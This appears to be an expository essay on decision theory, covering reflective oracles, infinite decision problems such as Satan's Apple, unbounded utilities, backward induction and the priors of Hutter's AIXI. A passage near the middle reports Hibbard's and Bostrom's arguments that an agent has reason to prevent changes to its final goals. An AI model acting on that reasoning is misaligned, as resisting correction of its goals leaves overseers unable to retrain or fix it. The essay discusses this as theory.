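A tie-breaking order is harmless as long as nobody else's behaviour depends on it. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, suppose that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and that each knows the other's code. If the first player is going to choose heads, the second predicts this and chooses tails. But the first predicts that and chooses tails too, which contradicts the assumption. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction, so the players cannot both predict each other correctly.

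More computing power doesn't help, because if each program tries to run the other, neither ever finishes. Even a device that could tell whether any ordinary program will halt would not be enough, because it could not in general predict programs that use the device.

In game theory, the usual solution is for each player to choose heads with probability 0.5. Each is then indifferent between heads and tails, so randomising is as good as choosing either one. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Breaking ties by a fixed order would rule out this equilibrium. If the first player always chose heads at a tie, the second would predict heads and choose tails, and the first would no longer face a tie.

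Fallenstein and colleagues show how agents could reach this equilibrium by reasoning about each other as ordinary parts of the world. The agents use a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions such as "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", even about programs that consult the oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above p, no if it is below, and may answer at random if it is exactly p. The random answers avoid the paradox that would normally arise when a program queries the oracle about its own output and then does the opposite. The oracle can answer yes half the time, and the program then outputs 1 half the time.

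An agent with two actions, 0 and 1, can use the oracle to choose. With utilities between 0 and 1, it describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(EU(1) − EU(0) + 1) / 2

and asks whether this is greater than 1/2. Let action 1 be heads. If the first player's opponent chooses heads with probability 0.6, heads is worth 0.6 and tails 0.4, so the formula gives 0.6 and the player chooses heads. At a tie it gives exactly 1/2, which is the one case where the oracle may answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle produces it.

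Equal probabilities do not always work. Suppose the first player wins $2 instead of $1 when both choose heads. The second player must then choose heads with probability 1/3, because only then do heads and tails give the first player the same expected payoff, 2/3 of a dollar. The second player is also indifferent at this equilibrium, but if they tossed a fair coin, the first player would choose heads every time. The rule in *Making decisions* would therefore fail in this game.

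A player at equilibrium gains nothing by randomising, since both actions have the same expected utility given what the opponent does. Randomising is necessary because otherwise the players could not all predict each other correctly. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the result to Bayesian players who learn about each other over repeated rounds. If their prior is built on a reflective oracle and they know the game, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round eventually choose heads about half the time.

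### When no policy is best

Sometimes no action has the highest expected utility, because for every action there is a better one. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, cite John Pollock's example of the "EverBetter wine". Suppose the wine is worth n/(n+1) if the agent drinks it on day n, and 0 if the agent never drinks it. The value rises each day towards 1 but never reaches it, so no day is the best one to drink. An agent that always prefers to wait never drinks the wine and gets 0, whereas an agent that follows the rule "drink on day 99" gets 0.99.

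That rule is not optimal either, because drinking on day 100 is slightly better. Every policy is worse than some other policy, so the claim that no policy has higher expected utility than the agent's is false for every agent. The recursion also fails, because there is no last day to work backwards from and no policy reaches the upper limit of 1.

*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes this type of problem as a discontinuity at infinity. The utility of waiting approaches 1 as the wait gets longer, but waiting for ever has a utility of 0. An agent can face this problem even if its preferences have no obvious fault.

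A fixed tie-breaking order can also lead to a worse outcome when the sequence of choices is infinite. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine Fred, who has to say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize only if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so every choice is a tie. If he broke ties in dictionary order, which puts 0 before 1, he would always say "0" and win nothing. The opposite order would win him the prize, and tossing a coin each time would win it with probability 1. Unlike the wine case, this one has an optimal policy (always say "1"), but the step-by-step rule can miss it. The earlier argument that tie-breaking does no harm relied on working backwards from a last step, which Fred doesn't have.

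Arntzenius and colleagues don't think this settles whether Fred is irrational. If he could have formed an intention at the start to say "1" every time, and this would have made him more likely to say it every time, then he was irrational not to form it. If he couldn't have formed that intention, none of his choices was a mistake.

### Satan's Apple

The main example in Arntzenius and colleagues' paper is Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible.

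Satan tells Eve to consider one piece at a time. If she takes finitely many of the other pieces, taking piece 1 gets her more apple at no risk. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she has to leave anyway, so she may as well have piece 1 too. Taking it is better in either case, and the same is true of every other piece. So Eve takes them all and has to leave.

Arntzenius and colleagues reject Satan's inference for the case where Eve chooses all her pieces at once. Each piece is worth adding to any given set, but it doesn't follow that she should take all of them. The inference would be valid for a finite choice, such as putting together an outfit. If green trousers improve every possible outfit, the best outfit must include them. But that argument assumes there is a best outfit, and Eve has no best set of pieces, since adding one more piece improves any finite set.

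In the harder version, Eve decides about the pieces one after another, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. What she should do now depends on how she expects each choice to affect the later ones. If she thinks that taking piece 1 would lead her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. But if she is sure that each choice has no effect on later ones, taking each piece is better. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality then requires her to take every piece and so lose her place in the Garden.

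To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles. Each adviser cares only about Eve's interests and decides about one piece. Adviser 37 cannot influence the others, so the best he can do for Eve is recommend that she take piece 37. This reasoning assumes causal decision theory. Under evidential decision theory, if adviser 37 thinks the others are like him, refusing his piece is evidence that they will refuse theirs, which gives him a reason to refuse.

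### Unbounded utility

The wine's utility never exceeds 1, but if a utility function has no upper limit, an expected utility can be infinite. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and the player gains 2^n units of utility if the first tails comes on toss n. The probability of that is 1/2^n, so each value of n adds 1 to the expected utility, and the total is infinite. The agent would give up any finite amount of utility to play, even though every possible prize is finite.

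The agent also can't rank its options sensibly. The game, the game plus a guaranteed bonus of 1, and a one-in-a-million chance of playing the game all have infinite expected utility, so they are tied. If the agent breaks ties by dictionary order, it could choose the one-in-a-million chance over the game itself.

*Trust in Bayes*, an online essay, discusses an argument by the philosopher Vann McGee that any agent with an unbounded utility function is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent finds favourable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Arntzenius and colleagues give a version in which the coin again determines the results:

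| | First tails on toss 1 | First tails on toss 2 | First tails on toss 3 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | 9 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | −10 | 21 | 0.125 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | −22 | 0.0625 |

Bet 4 also gains 45 if the first tails is on toss 4, and the series continues in the same way for ever. Every bet has a positive expected gain, but each column adds up to −1, so an agent that accepts all the bets is certain to lose 1. The first n bets together have an expected gain of 2 − 1/2^n, which approaches 2 as n grows. As in the wine example, the agent can accept the first thousand bets and stop. It will not have maximised its expected gain, because there is no maximum.

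Another of their examples uses two lottery tickets, A and B, whose values are powers of 2 and have infinite expectations. If A is worth $4, B is worth $8 with probability 3/7 and $2 with probability 4/7, an average of about $4.57. The same odds of doubling or halving apply to every value of A above $1, and if A is worth $1, B is worth $2. An agent that holds A therefore expects B to be worth more, whatever A is worth, and pays a cent to swap. But A's value depends on B's in the same way, so the agent then pays another cent to swap back, and ends up with its original ticket and two cents less.

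In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, De Blanc (2009) shows that if an agent like AIXI has an unbounded utility function, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. He assumes that the prior gives a positive probability to every computable environment, and that a program can find observations that guarantee utility above any chosen number. If a program can also find observations that guarantee utility below any chosen number, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

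The proof compares how fast utilities grow with how fast probabilities shrink. Under a prior like AIXI's, probabilities shrink at a steady rate as programs get longer, but the largest number that a program of a given length can produce eventually outgrows every computable function of that length. For each such number, some environment delivers at least that much utility and needs only a slightly longer program to describe it. For infinitely many of these environments, probability times utility is therefore at least 1, so the expected-utility sum has no finite value. Learning doesn't help, because after any finite history, some environments still match everything the agent has observed and deliver enormous utilities later.

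In the wine example, the agent can tell that 0.99 is better than 0, but under de Blanc's assumptions it cannot compare any two policies. One of those assumptions, which de Blanc himself considers philosophically questionable, is that utility depends on the agent's perceptions and not on the things it perceives.

### Possible remedies

A bounded utility function prevents infinite expectations, so it resolves the problems raised by the St Petersburg game and de Blanc's theorem. It doesn't help with the wine, where utility already lies between 0 and 1. Arntzenius and colleagues also think that a bound would exclude reasonable preferences. They imagine Methuselah, who would give up a sure dollar for any nonzero chance of extra years of life, provided there were enough of them. His preferences seem coherent, but no bounded utility function can represent them if his probabilities match the true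 chances.

They also argue that bounding utility misses the source of the trouble, which is that a sum over infinitely many transactions can behave in ways that no finite sum can. Suppose infinitely many friends stand in a line, numbered from 0, and friend n hands n dollars to friend n − 1. Everyone receives one dollar more than they give away, even though the example involves no bets or unbounded utility functions.

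Limiting the agent to finitely many options guarantees a best one, but the limit has to apply to complete policies. The wine drinker has only two actions each day but infinitely many policies, because there are infinitely many days. If the agent must drink by day 99 or not at all, it drinks on day 99, so the designer's choice of deadline determines when it drinks. Arntzenius and colleagues regard a ban on infinite problems as a last resort.

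According to Leike and Hutter, an optimal policy exists even with an infinite future if rewards are bounded, the agent has finitely many actions and possible observations at each step, and it discounts later rewards steeply enough that the discount weights have a finite sum. If each day's delay reduces the value of the wine by 10%, for example, its value on day n is 0.9^n × n/(n+1). This is highest on day 3, at about 0.547, so the agent drinks the wine then. Discounting solves the problem by changing the utility function, and an agent that doesn't mind waiting has no reason to discount.

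The agent could also settle for a policy that is close enough to the ceiling, such as "drink on day 99", which is within 0.01 of it. If utility is unbounded, there may be no ceiling. Arntzenius and colleagues give the example of someone who can choose any finite lifespan and values every extra year equally. They suggest ranking the options, with two years better than one and so on, without calling any of them rational outright.

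Their preferred remedy for choices made over time is binding, the ability to commit irrevocably to a plan. Eve could bind herself to take the first million pieces and no more. A better plan always exists, but this one would keep her in the Garden. An ordinary resolution isn't enough, because after a million pieces she would still prefer to take the next one. The commitment also has to be perfectly reliable. If each later piece had even an independent one-in-ten-million chance of tempting her, she would take infinitely many with probability 1.

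Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that when agents who cannot bind themselves do badly, it is because of that inability and not because they are irrational. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) shows that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it.

For a perfect Bayesian agent, the outcome of the dispute depends on whether the agent chooses a whole policy at the start or one action at a time. Hay's definition scores whole agents, so it ranks an agent built to stop after a million pieces above one that reconsiders at every piece, regardless of who is to blame. His proof that the two ways of choosing agree assumes that the agent takes its own later choices into account. Eve does this when she decides about each piece, but she treats those later choices as fixed, and there is no last choice from which she could work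 back to a better plan.

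## Why can no other agent do better by the same probabilities and utilities?

Eve has no best plan because her choices never end. A best policy exists if there is a last step and the agent has finitely many actions and possible observations at each step. The agent can follow that policy by choosing one action at a time.

The claim compares the agent with rivals that get the same observations and can take the same actions. This excludes someone who could see into the closed box, who would open it only when it was good and would expect 0.6 × 10 = 6 instead of 3.36, because they would have more information. A rival may calculate, follow a rule of thumb or act out of habit, but its behaviour is still a policy, so a proof about all policies covers every rival.

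### One observation and one action

Suppose the agent makes one observation and then acts once. A policy π assigns an action π(o) to each possible observation o. Before the observation, its expected utility is

EU(π) = Σ P(w) × P(o | w) × U(π(o), w)

summing over every world w and every observation o. By Bayes' rule, P(w) × P(o | w) equals P(o) × P(w | o), so the terms can be grouped by observation:

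EU(π) = Σ P(o) × EU(π(o) | o)

Here EU(a | o) is the expected utility of action a conditional on o. The sum now has one term for each observation, and each term depends only on what the policy does after that observation. Changing the response to red, for example, doesn't change the term for green. Since P(o) is never negative and is the same for every policy, the total is highest when the policy responds to each observation with the action that has the highest EU(a | o). The perfect Bayesian agent does this, so no policy has a higher total.

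Good's theorem relies on the same grouping, but it compares only choosing with the observation and choosing without it, whereas this proof compares the agent's response with every other possible response. The University of Bath's lecture notes *Statistical Decision Theory* prove the same result with losses to minimise instead of utilities to maximise. The notes call the result "astounding" because it makes a seemingly intractable problem simple. With ten possible observations and ten actions, there are ten billion policies, but the agent can find the best one with 100 calculations, by evaluating each action after each observation.

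The box with the free test has only four policies, so one can check them all:

| Policy | Good box (H1) | Bad box (H2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always open | 10 | −12 | 1.2 |
| Never open | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open if green | 8 | −3.6 | 3.36 |
| Open if red | 2 | −8.4 | −2.16 |

The middle columns give each policy's average payoff for each kind of box. For example, a good box shows green 80% of the time, so "open if green" averages 0.8 × 10 = 8 on good boxes. The last column combines the two averages with weights 0.6 and 0.4.

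The agent arrives at "open if green" by choosing the better action after each light, without drawing up the table. "Always open" does better than this policy with good boxes, and "never open" does better with bad ones, but the agent doesn't know which kind it has.

Choosing at random doesn't help a rival either. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between "always open" and "open if green" would have an expected utility of 2.28, halfway between the two. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so no random mixture beats the best single policy. Ortega makes the same point about longer interactions, where every optimal random policy is a mixture of optimal deterministic ones.

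### Many steps

When the agent acts more than once, its policy has to cover every history that might arise. Ortega fits this case into Savage's theory by treating a whole policy as one act. If an environment responds in a fixed way to everything the agent might do, the environment and the policy together determine one complete history. Ortega represents chance as uncertainty about which such environment the agent faces. A policy's expected utility is then the average utility of the complete histories it might produce, weighted by their probabilities.

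The proof uses two values from the recursion. V(h) is the value of history h, and Q(h, a) is the value of taking action a after h, both assuming that all later choices are optimal. Let V_π(h) be the expected utility of following a policy π from h onwards. The aim is to show that V_π(h) is never greater than V(h).

1. At the end there are no choices left, so V_π(h) and V(h) are equal.
2. Now take an earlier history h, and suppose the claim holds for every history that is one step longer. If π takes action a after h, then V_π(h) is the average of V_π(h, a, o) over the possible observations o. By assumption, each of these values is at most V(h, a, o), so their average is at most Q(h, a).
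3. V(h) is the highest Q(h, a) of any action, so V_π(h) is at most V(h).

Repeating steps 2 and 3 back to the beginning shows that no policy is worth more than V of the empty history. The perfect agent always takes the action with the highest Q(h, a), so its policy is worth exactly that much.

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with developing this method, known as backward induction, in 1913 to prove that chess has optimal strategies. The paper also proves the converse, that every policy that is optimal in the sense of the Bellman equations satisfies the recursion. If a policy took an inferior action after a history it had a chance of reaching, replacing that action with a better one would raise its total. A policy can therefore depart from the recursion without lowering its total only after histories it has zero probability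 of reaching.

Backward induction also saves a lot of calculation in *Adaptive Sensing beyond Non-Adaptive Information Limits* (2026), which applies it to a search among 16 possibilities. At each step, the system chooses one of 16 measurements and gets one of two results. At the end, it scores its final probabilities by how little uncertainty they leave. With three measurements, a policy specifies the first, a second for each of two results, and a third for each of four pairs of results. Those seven choices allow 16^7 policies, or about 268 million. Backward induction requires at most 16,912 calculations, one for each of the 16 measurements at each of 1 + 32 + 1,024 histories.

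Optimality needs no separate proof when the agent has to learn about its environment. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* begins with an agent that knows the true odds of its environment, as a blackjack player can, and calls a policy optimal if no other leads to a higher expected reward there. Ortega extends this to an agent that doesn't know its environment. Such an agent can plan as if its averaged predictions described a single real environment. In the box example, it plans with a 0.6 chance of green, although neither kind of box has exactly that chance of showing green.

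### The plan and the later choice

An agent facing a problem with several steps can choose a complete policy at the start and carry it out, or it can wait until it reaches each choice and decide then. Decision theorists call these the normal form and the extensive form. *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* (2011) investigates when the two agree. In its main example, someone can take scones now or go on to a choice between cake and ice cream. Suppose they plan to refuse the scones and have ice cream. If they would also choose ice cream when offered only cake or ice cream, their solution is "subtree perfect", meaning that what they do in the later part of a problem doesn't depend on the larger problem around it.

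An expected-utility maximiser has this property. Take any history h that the agent has a chance of reaching under its plan. The plan's expected utility at the start consists of a contribution from the cases that never reach h, plus

P(h) × (the expected utility, given h, of what the agent does from h onwards)

What the agent does after h affects only the second factor. An action that would be better at h would therefore also have made the whole plan better. Since the best plan cannot be improved, the agent never has a reason to abandon it at h.

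Other rules for choosing can lack this property. One well-known rule is to compare each option with the best option for a good box and for a bad box, and choose the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. By this rule, "open if green" is the best plan in the table. It falls short by 2 if the box is good (8 instead of 10) and by 3.6 if it is bad (−3.6 instead of 0), so its largest shortfall is 3.6. The other plans have largest shortfalls of 8.4, 10 and 12. But if the light shows green and the agent applies the rule again, opening the box could fall short by 12, if the box is bad, and leaving it could fall short by only 10, if the box is good. By the rule, the agent should now leave the box, which contradicts the original plan. An agent that applied the rule at each step would never open any box.

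Whether an agent's later choices match its plan also depends on conditioning. Suppose an agent plans to open the box only after green, but sees red and fails to update. It still gives the box a 0.6 chance of being good, so it opens the box. An agent that ignores the light in this way always opens the box, which lowers its expected utility from 3.36 to 1.2. Conditioning gives the agent the probabilities that lead it to carry out its own best plan.

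*A Comparative Tutorial of Bayesian Sequential Design and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that if an agent will choose optimally from now on, its expected utility today equals the probability-weighted average of its expected utilities after the next observation. In the box example, the 3.36 that the agent expects before the test is the weighted average of 5.6 after green and 0 after red. The light can raise or lower the agent's expected utility, but the agent cannot expect it to rise on average, because the 3.36 already includes the benefit of seeing the light.

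Besides the amount of computation, Ortega's other main complaint about the classical theory is that the agent must decide what it would do in every situation before it first interacts with the environment. This is less of a burden because the two forms agree. The agent has to consider its later choices to evaluate its first action, but it need not store them. It can work out each action again when it is needed and will reach the same decision, provided that it breaks ties by the same fixed order.

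### What the proof assumes

The proof depends on four conditions.

- The environment responds only to the agent's actions. Hay builds this into his definition of an agent as a system isolated from its environment except for its inputs and outputs. In the formulas, P(o | h, a) depends on the action and not on the policy behind it. Suppose instead that a supplier gave bad boxes to anyone who would open one after a green light. The agent's response to green would then affect which box it got, and so also what it should do after red. It could no longer choose the best response to each light separately. *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* makes a similar assumption and leaves open what happens without it.
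- A best action exists at every step, and the expected utilities are finite. The University of Bath notes state their theorem only for problems that have a best rule, and add that a finite set of decisions guarantees one. In the case of the wine that improves every day, there is no best policy for the agent to follow.
- Calculation is free. If working out how to respond to the light took 2.2 units of utility, the agent would be left with 1.16, and a rival that opened every box without thinking would do better with 1.2.
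- One utility function and one set of probabilities score every policy. This does not require the rivals to have that utility function or those probabilities themselves. A rival might have no probabilities at all, but the comparison still evaluates its policy by the agent's.

### Why the utility function must stay fixed

Comparing agents' expected utilities can show which agent chose better only if the same utility function is used for both. An agent that gave every outcome a utility of 1,000 would have an expected utility of 1,000 whatever it did, but that wouldn't mean it chose better than an agent with an expected utility of 3.36. Hammond notes in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games* that the theory doesn't fix a utility function's unit or zero, so the two numbers have no common scale. A collector who wants boxes to stay sealed and an agent that wants what is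 inside them can each be optimal by their own utility function, and the theorem doesn't rank one above the other.

The utility function also has to stay the same over time, or the agent may later choose differently from its plan. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a man who cares about pain except when it falls on a future Tuesday. On Monday he would agree to agony on Tuesday to avoid a slight ache on Wednesday. When Tuesday arrives, he cares about the agony and would gladly swap it for the ache. Even if he calculates perfectly on both days, he scores the two outcomes with a different utility function on each, so the proof doesn't apply to him.

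The theorem gives an agent a reason not to change its utility function. Suppose that before seeing the light, the agent could take a pill that would make it count a bad box as a loss of 2 instead of 12. It would then open the box after either light, and by its new function this policy would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2. But the agent decides whether to take the pill by its present function. By that function, taking the pill is worth 1.2, because the agent would then always open the box, and refusing it is worth 3.36, because the agent would open the box only if the light is green, so it refuses.

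The same reasoning applies to any pill that changes the agent's utility function. After taking it, the agent would follow the policy that is best by the new function. That policy can't be worth more by the old function than the one the agent would have followed anyway, which was already the best by that function. Hibbard shows that, under some usual assumptions, agents able to modify their own utility functions will not choose to.

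*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes the argument more generally. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. This applies only to final goals. The agent will often revise its intermediate goals as it learns, just as an agent that planned to open the box drops the plan after seeing a red light. Bostrom thinks keeping its goals may matter more than survival for software that can copy itself, because a copy with the same goals can carry on the work when a survivor with different goals would not.

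The argument assumes that the change affects the world only through the agent's later actions. Bostrom lists exceptions, such as an agent that makes keeping promises a final goal so that others will trust it.

### Is the agent optimal merely by definition?

One might object that the result is circular. The theory defines the best agent as the one with the highest expected utility, so an agent that maximises expected utility is best by definition.

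Hay defines an optimal agent as one with maximal expected utility, so by definition no agent has higher expected utility. He still has to derive what such an agent does, and the answer is the recursion. The perfect Bayesian agent is instead defined by a procedure for choosing the next action, and this definition doesn't compare the resulting policy with others. We therefore need to prove that applying the procedure one step at a time gives the highest total expected utility over a whole life.

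The claim that choosing step by step gives the best plan is not true by definition, because it depends on the decision rule and on whether there is a last step. It fails under the rule that minimises the largest shortfall, and it can fail when there is no last step, as in Fred's case.

The choice of standard, however, comes from the definition. Someone who ranks policies by their worst average payoff will choose "never open", because the other three all lose something if the box is bad. The proof shows that this person's policy has a lower expected utility, but not that they are mistaken. They may not care about expected utility, and persuading them to care would take a different argument. The proof also doesn't show that the agent's aims are worth having or that its beliefs are sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that decision theory sets these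 questions aside.

### Expected success and actual success

The theorem compares averages, so a worse policy can still do better on a particular occasion. "Always open" does better than "open if green" when the box is good and the light is red, which happens 12% of the time. "Never open" does better when the box is bad and the light is green, which also happens 12% of the time. So there is a 24% chance that one of these simpler policies will turn out better than the agent's. Someone who opens a box after a red light and finds it good has done better than the perfect agent would have, without having found a better policy.

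Luck matters less over a long series. Suppose the agent faces 100 separate boxes of this kind, and the long-run proportions of good boxes and green lights match its probabilities. "Open if green" will finish ahead of "always open" by 216 on average, with a standard deviation of about 69. "Always open" would finish ahead only about once in a thousand such series.

This calculation, unlike the proof, assumes that the agent's probabilities are right. Ortega distinguishes subjective expected utility, which the agent calculates from its own predictions, from true expected utility, which depends on how the environment actually behaves. He says that an agent "knows" its environment if its predictions match the environment's real probabilities after every possible history. The two kinds of expected utility are then equal, so the policy that the agent calculates to be best actually is best. Otherwise,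 Ortega writes, little can be said in general about how the two compare.

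## How well does it do when its probabilities are wrong?

For the box with the free test, we can calculate exactly how much an agent loses by having a wrong prior. Suppose that in the long run a proportion p of the boxes are good. "Open if green" then averages 8p − 3.6(1 − p) = 11.6p − 3.6 per box, "always open" averages 22p − 12, and "never open" averages 0. "Open if green" is the best policy for any p between about 0.31 and 0.81, so an agent with a prior of 0.6 loses nothing if the right figure is 0.4 or 0.75, because it would have followed the same policy had it known.

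Outside that range, the error lowers the agent's average payoff. If only a fifth of the boxes are good, "open if green" averages −1.28 per box, and the agent would do better to leave them all closed. An agent with a prior of 0.9 would do much worse, because it would open every box and average −7.6. Underestimating the share of good boxes does less harm here. If 90% of the boxes are good, "open if green" averages 6.84, only 0.96 less than opening all of them.

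The agent can also be wrong about the test. It believes that a bad box shows green with probability 0.3. If 60% of the boxes are good, its policy remains the best until the true probability exceeds 0.75. Above that, bad boxes show red hardly more often than good ones, so a red light is too weak as evidence that a box is bad to act on.

### AIXI and its prior

In the box example, the agent is wrong about one or two numbers. Hutter's AIXI has a much larger problem, because it starts with almost no knowledge of its environment. Its database contains every environment whose behaviour a computer program can work out, including environments that involve chance. The prior weight of an environment ν is

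w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. The program runs on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

AIXI chooses its actions like any other perfect Bayesian agent, with reward as its utility. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later ones count for less. For convenience, we put values on the same scale, so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1.

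Like any Bayesian agent, AIXI is optimal by the standard of its own prior. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out, this does not mean that it gets the highest reward in every environment. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the agent from rewards to any continuous utility function, roughly one where events in the very distant future make little difference. The paper also warns that objective guarantees are hard to prove for agents meant for so many environments.

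### Pareto optimality

Hutter looked for a merit of the Bayes-optimal policy that depends less directly on the weights. A policy is Pareto optimal across a set of environments if no other policy earns at least as much expected reward in all of them and more in at least one. He proves in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that the Bayes-optimal policy is always Pareto optimal.

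1. The agent's expected reward from a policy π is the sum of w(ν) × V(π, ν) over all environments.
2. Suppose a rival policy does at least as well as the agent's in every environment and better in one. Every weight is positive, so the rival's sum is larger.
3. The agent's policy already has the largest sum of any policy, so there is no such rival.

The proof works for any set of environments and any positive weights. But Pareto optimality is a weak requirement. Of the four policies for the box, it rules out only "open if red", which does worse than "open if green" on both kinds of box. "Always open" meets it, although the agent values that policy at 1.2 and its own at 3.36.

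Hutter therefore adds a stronger property, balanced Pareto optimality. A rival may do better in some environments, but its gains, weighted by the prior, cannot exceed its weighted losses elsewhere. "Always open" gains 2 on good boxes and loses 8.4 on bad ones. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the gain is 1.2 and the loss is 3.36.

If a rival loses in only one environment and gains in only one other, its gain can be at most its loss times the weight of the first environment divided by the weight of the second. AIXI's prior gives less weight to environments that take more bits to describe, so this limit is strict when the rival gains in the simpler environment and loose when it gains in the more complex one. For example, a rival that loses 0.001 in one environment could gain about 1 in another that takes 10 more bits to describe, because the second has 1/1,024 of the weight.

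The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that balanced Pareto optimality is the same as having the highest expected reward under the prior. Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence is also this expected reward. It scores an agent by its average reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. AIXI gets the top score because the measure uses AIXI's own prior.

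### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that every policy, however foolish, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

1. Suppose a rival dominates π. In some environment the rival does better, so there is a history after which the two policies act differently.
2. Construct an environment that produces exactly this history. It then pays 1 at every later step if the agent takes π's action, and 0 at every later step if the agent takes any other.
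3. A program for this environment has to store only one finite history and one action. The environment is therefore computable, even if π is not, and belongs to the class.
4. π does better than the rival in this environment, so the rival does not dominate π after all.

One can do the same to the box. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the box is of a third kind, which shows each light half the time and pays 10 if opened after red and −12 if opened after green. "Open if red" averages 5 on this kind of box, and no other policy averages more than 0. "Open if red" is therefore no longer dominated, though it is still a very bad policy and its expected utility has barely changed.

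Hutter's theorem remains true, but it no longer distinguishes AIXI from an agent that acts at random. Leike and Hutter add that the environment they constructed is simple enough to belong to much smaller classes of environments too, so restricting AIXI to a smaller class would not necessarily help.

### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter's second result concerns balanced Pareto optimality, which distinguishes between policies but depends on the prior. A program's length depends on which universal machine runs it, and switching machines changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits. This is fairly harmless for pure prediction, because the total number of errors changes by at most a constant. They show that no such guarantee is possible for an agent that acts.

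"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" constructs a "dogmatic prior" from any computable policy, such as "do nothing". This prior gives about 99% of its weight to an environment that behaves just as AIXI's original prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. It shares the remaining 1% among all computable environments in their original proportions.

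Every computable environment still has positive weight, so this is a legitimate prior for AIXI. Disobeying has an expected value of at most about 0.01, because the agent is 99% sure that it would receive no reward afterwards. The agent therefore obeys if obeying has a higher value than 0.01. It never learns that the threat is empty, because the punishing environment and the original prior make identical predictions while it obeys, so no observation shifts weight between them.

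With a dogmatic prior, AIXI can do worse than random guessing. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and the prior makes AIXI follow a policy that gets every third digit right. AIXI then averages 1/3 per digit, while an agent that tosses a coin averages 1/2. AIXI avoids this problem only if it maximizes just the next reward. It then predicts well, because the prospect of later punishment doesn't affect its choices.

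An agent with a finite lifetime can also fail in a different way. Leike and Hutter describe an "indifference prior", under which a random code scrambles each of the agent's actions before it takes effect. Each action is then as likely as any other to produce a given effect, so all policies have the same expected utility over the whole lifetime, and the tie-breaking order determines everything the agent does.

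Some weightings of the intelligence measure also give AIXI a score near zero. Suppose that in one environment, AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If the measure gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999.

These priors are worst cases. Nobody has shown that an ordinary programming language would produce a dogmatic one, and Leike and Hutter call the machines they use unnatural. But it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. With the 1% figure above, programs written for the original machine need only about 7 extra bits on the dogmatic one, so a preference for machines that can easily simulate each other would not obviously exclude it. Markus Müller had earlier tried to find a natural machine by comparing how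 easily machines simulate each other, but he ended up proving that his method gives no answer. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a choice of machine.

### What learning can repair

An agent with a bad prior will often recover if it gives the true hypothesis some probability. Suppose it faces a long series of boxes and considers two hypotheses, that 60% of the boxes are good or that 20% are. It gives the first a probability of 0.99, but the second is true. Under the first hypothesis, 60% of the lights will be green, and under the second, 40%. If 40 of the first 100 lights are green, this evidence favours the second hypothesis by 1.5^20 to 1, or about 3,300 to 1. The agent now gives the second hypothesis a probability of about 0.97 and stops opening boxes.

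In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem known as the merging of opinions. If the agent gives the true environment a positive prior weight, then with probability 1 its predictions about everything it will observe converge to the true probabilities. This is because the agent's probability for any sequence of observations is at least the sequence's true probability times that weight. If the weight is 0.01, for example, the agent always gives what happens at least a hundredth of its true probability. If its predictions stayed wrong by a fixed amount, that fraction would eventually fall below a hundredth.

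*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* applies the theorem to values. The agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. But the agent might not learn the value of actions it doesn't take, so it may settle on an inferior policy whose value it knows exactly.

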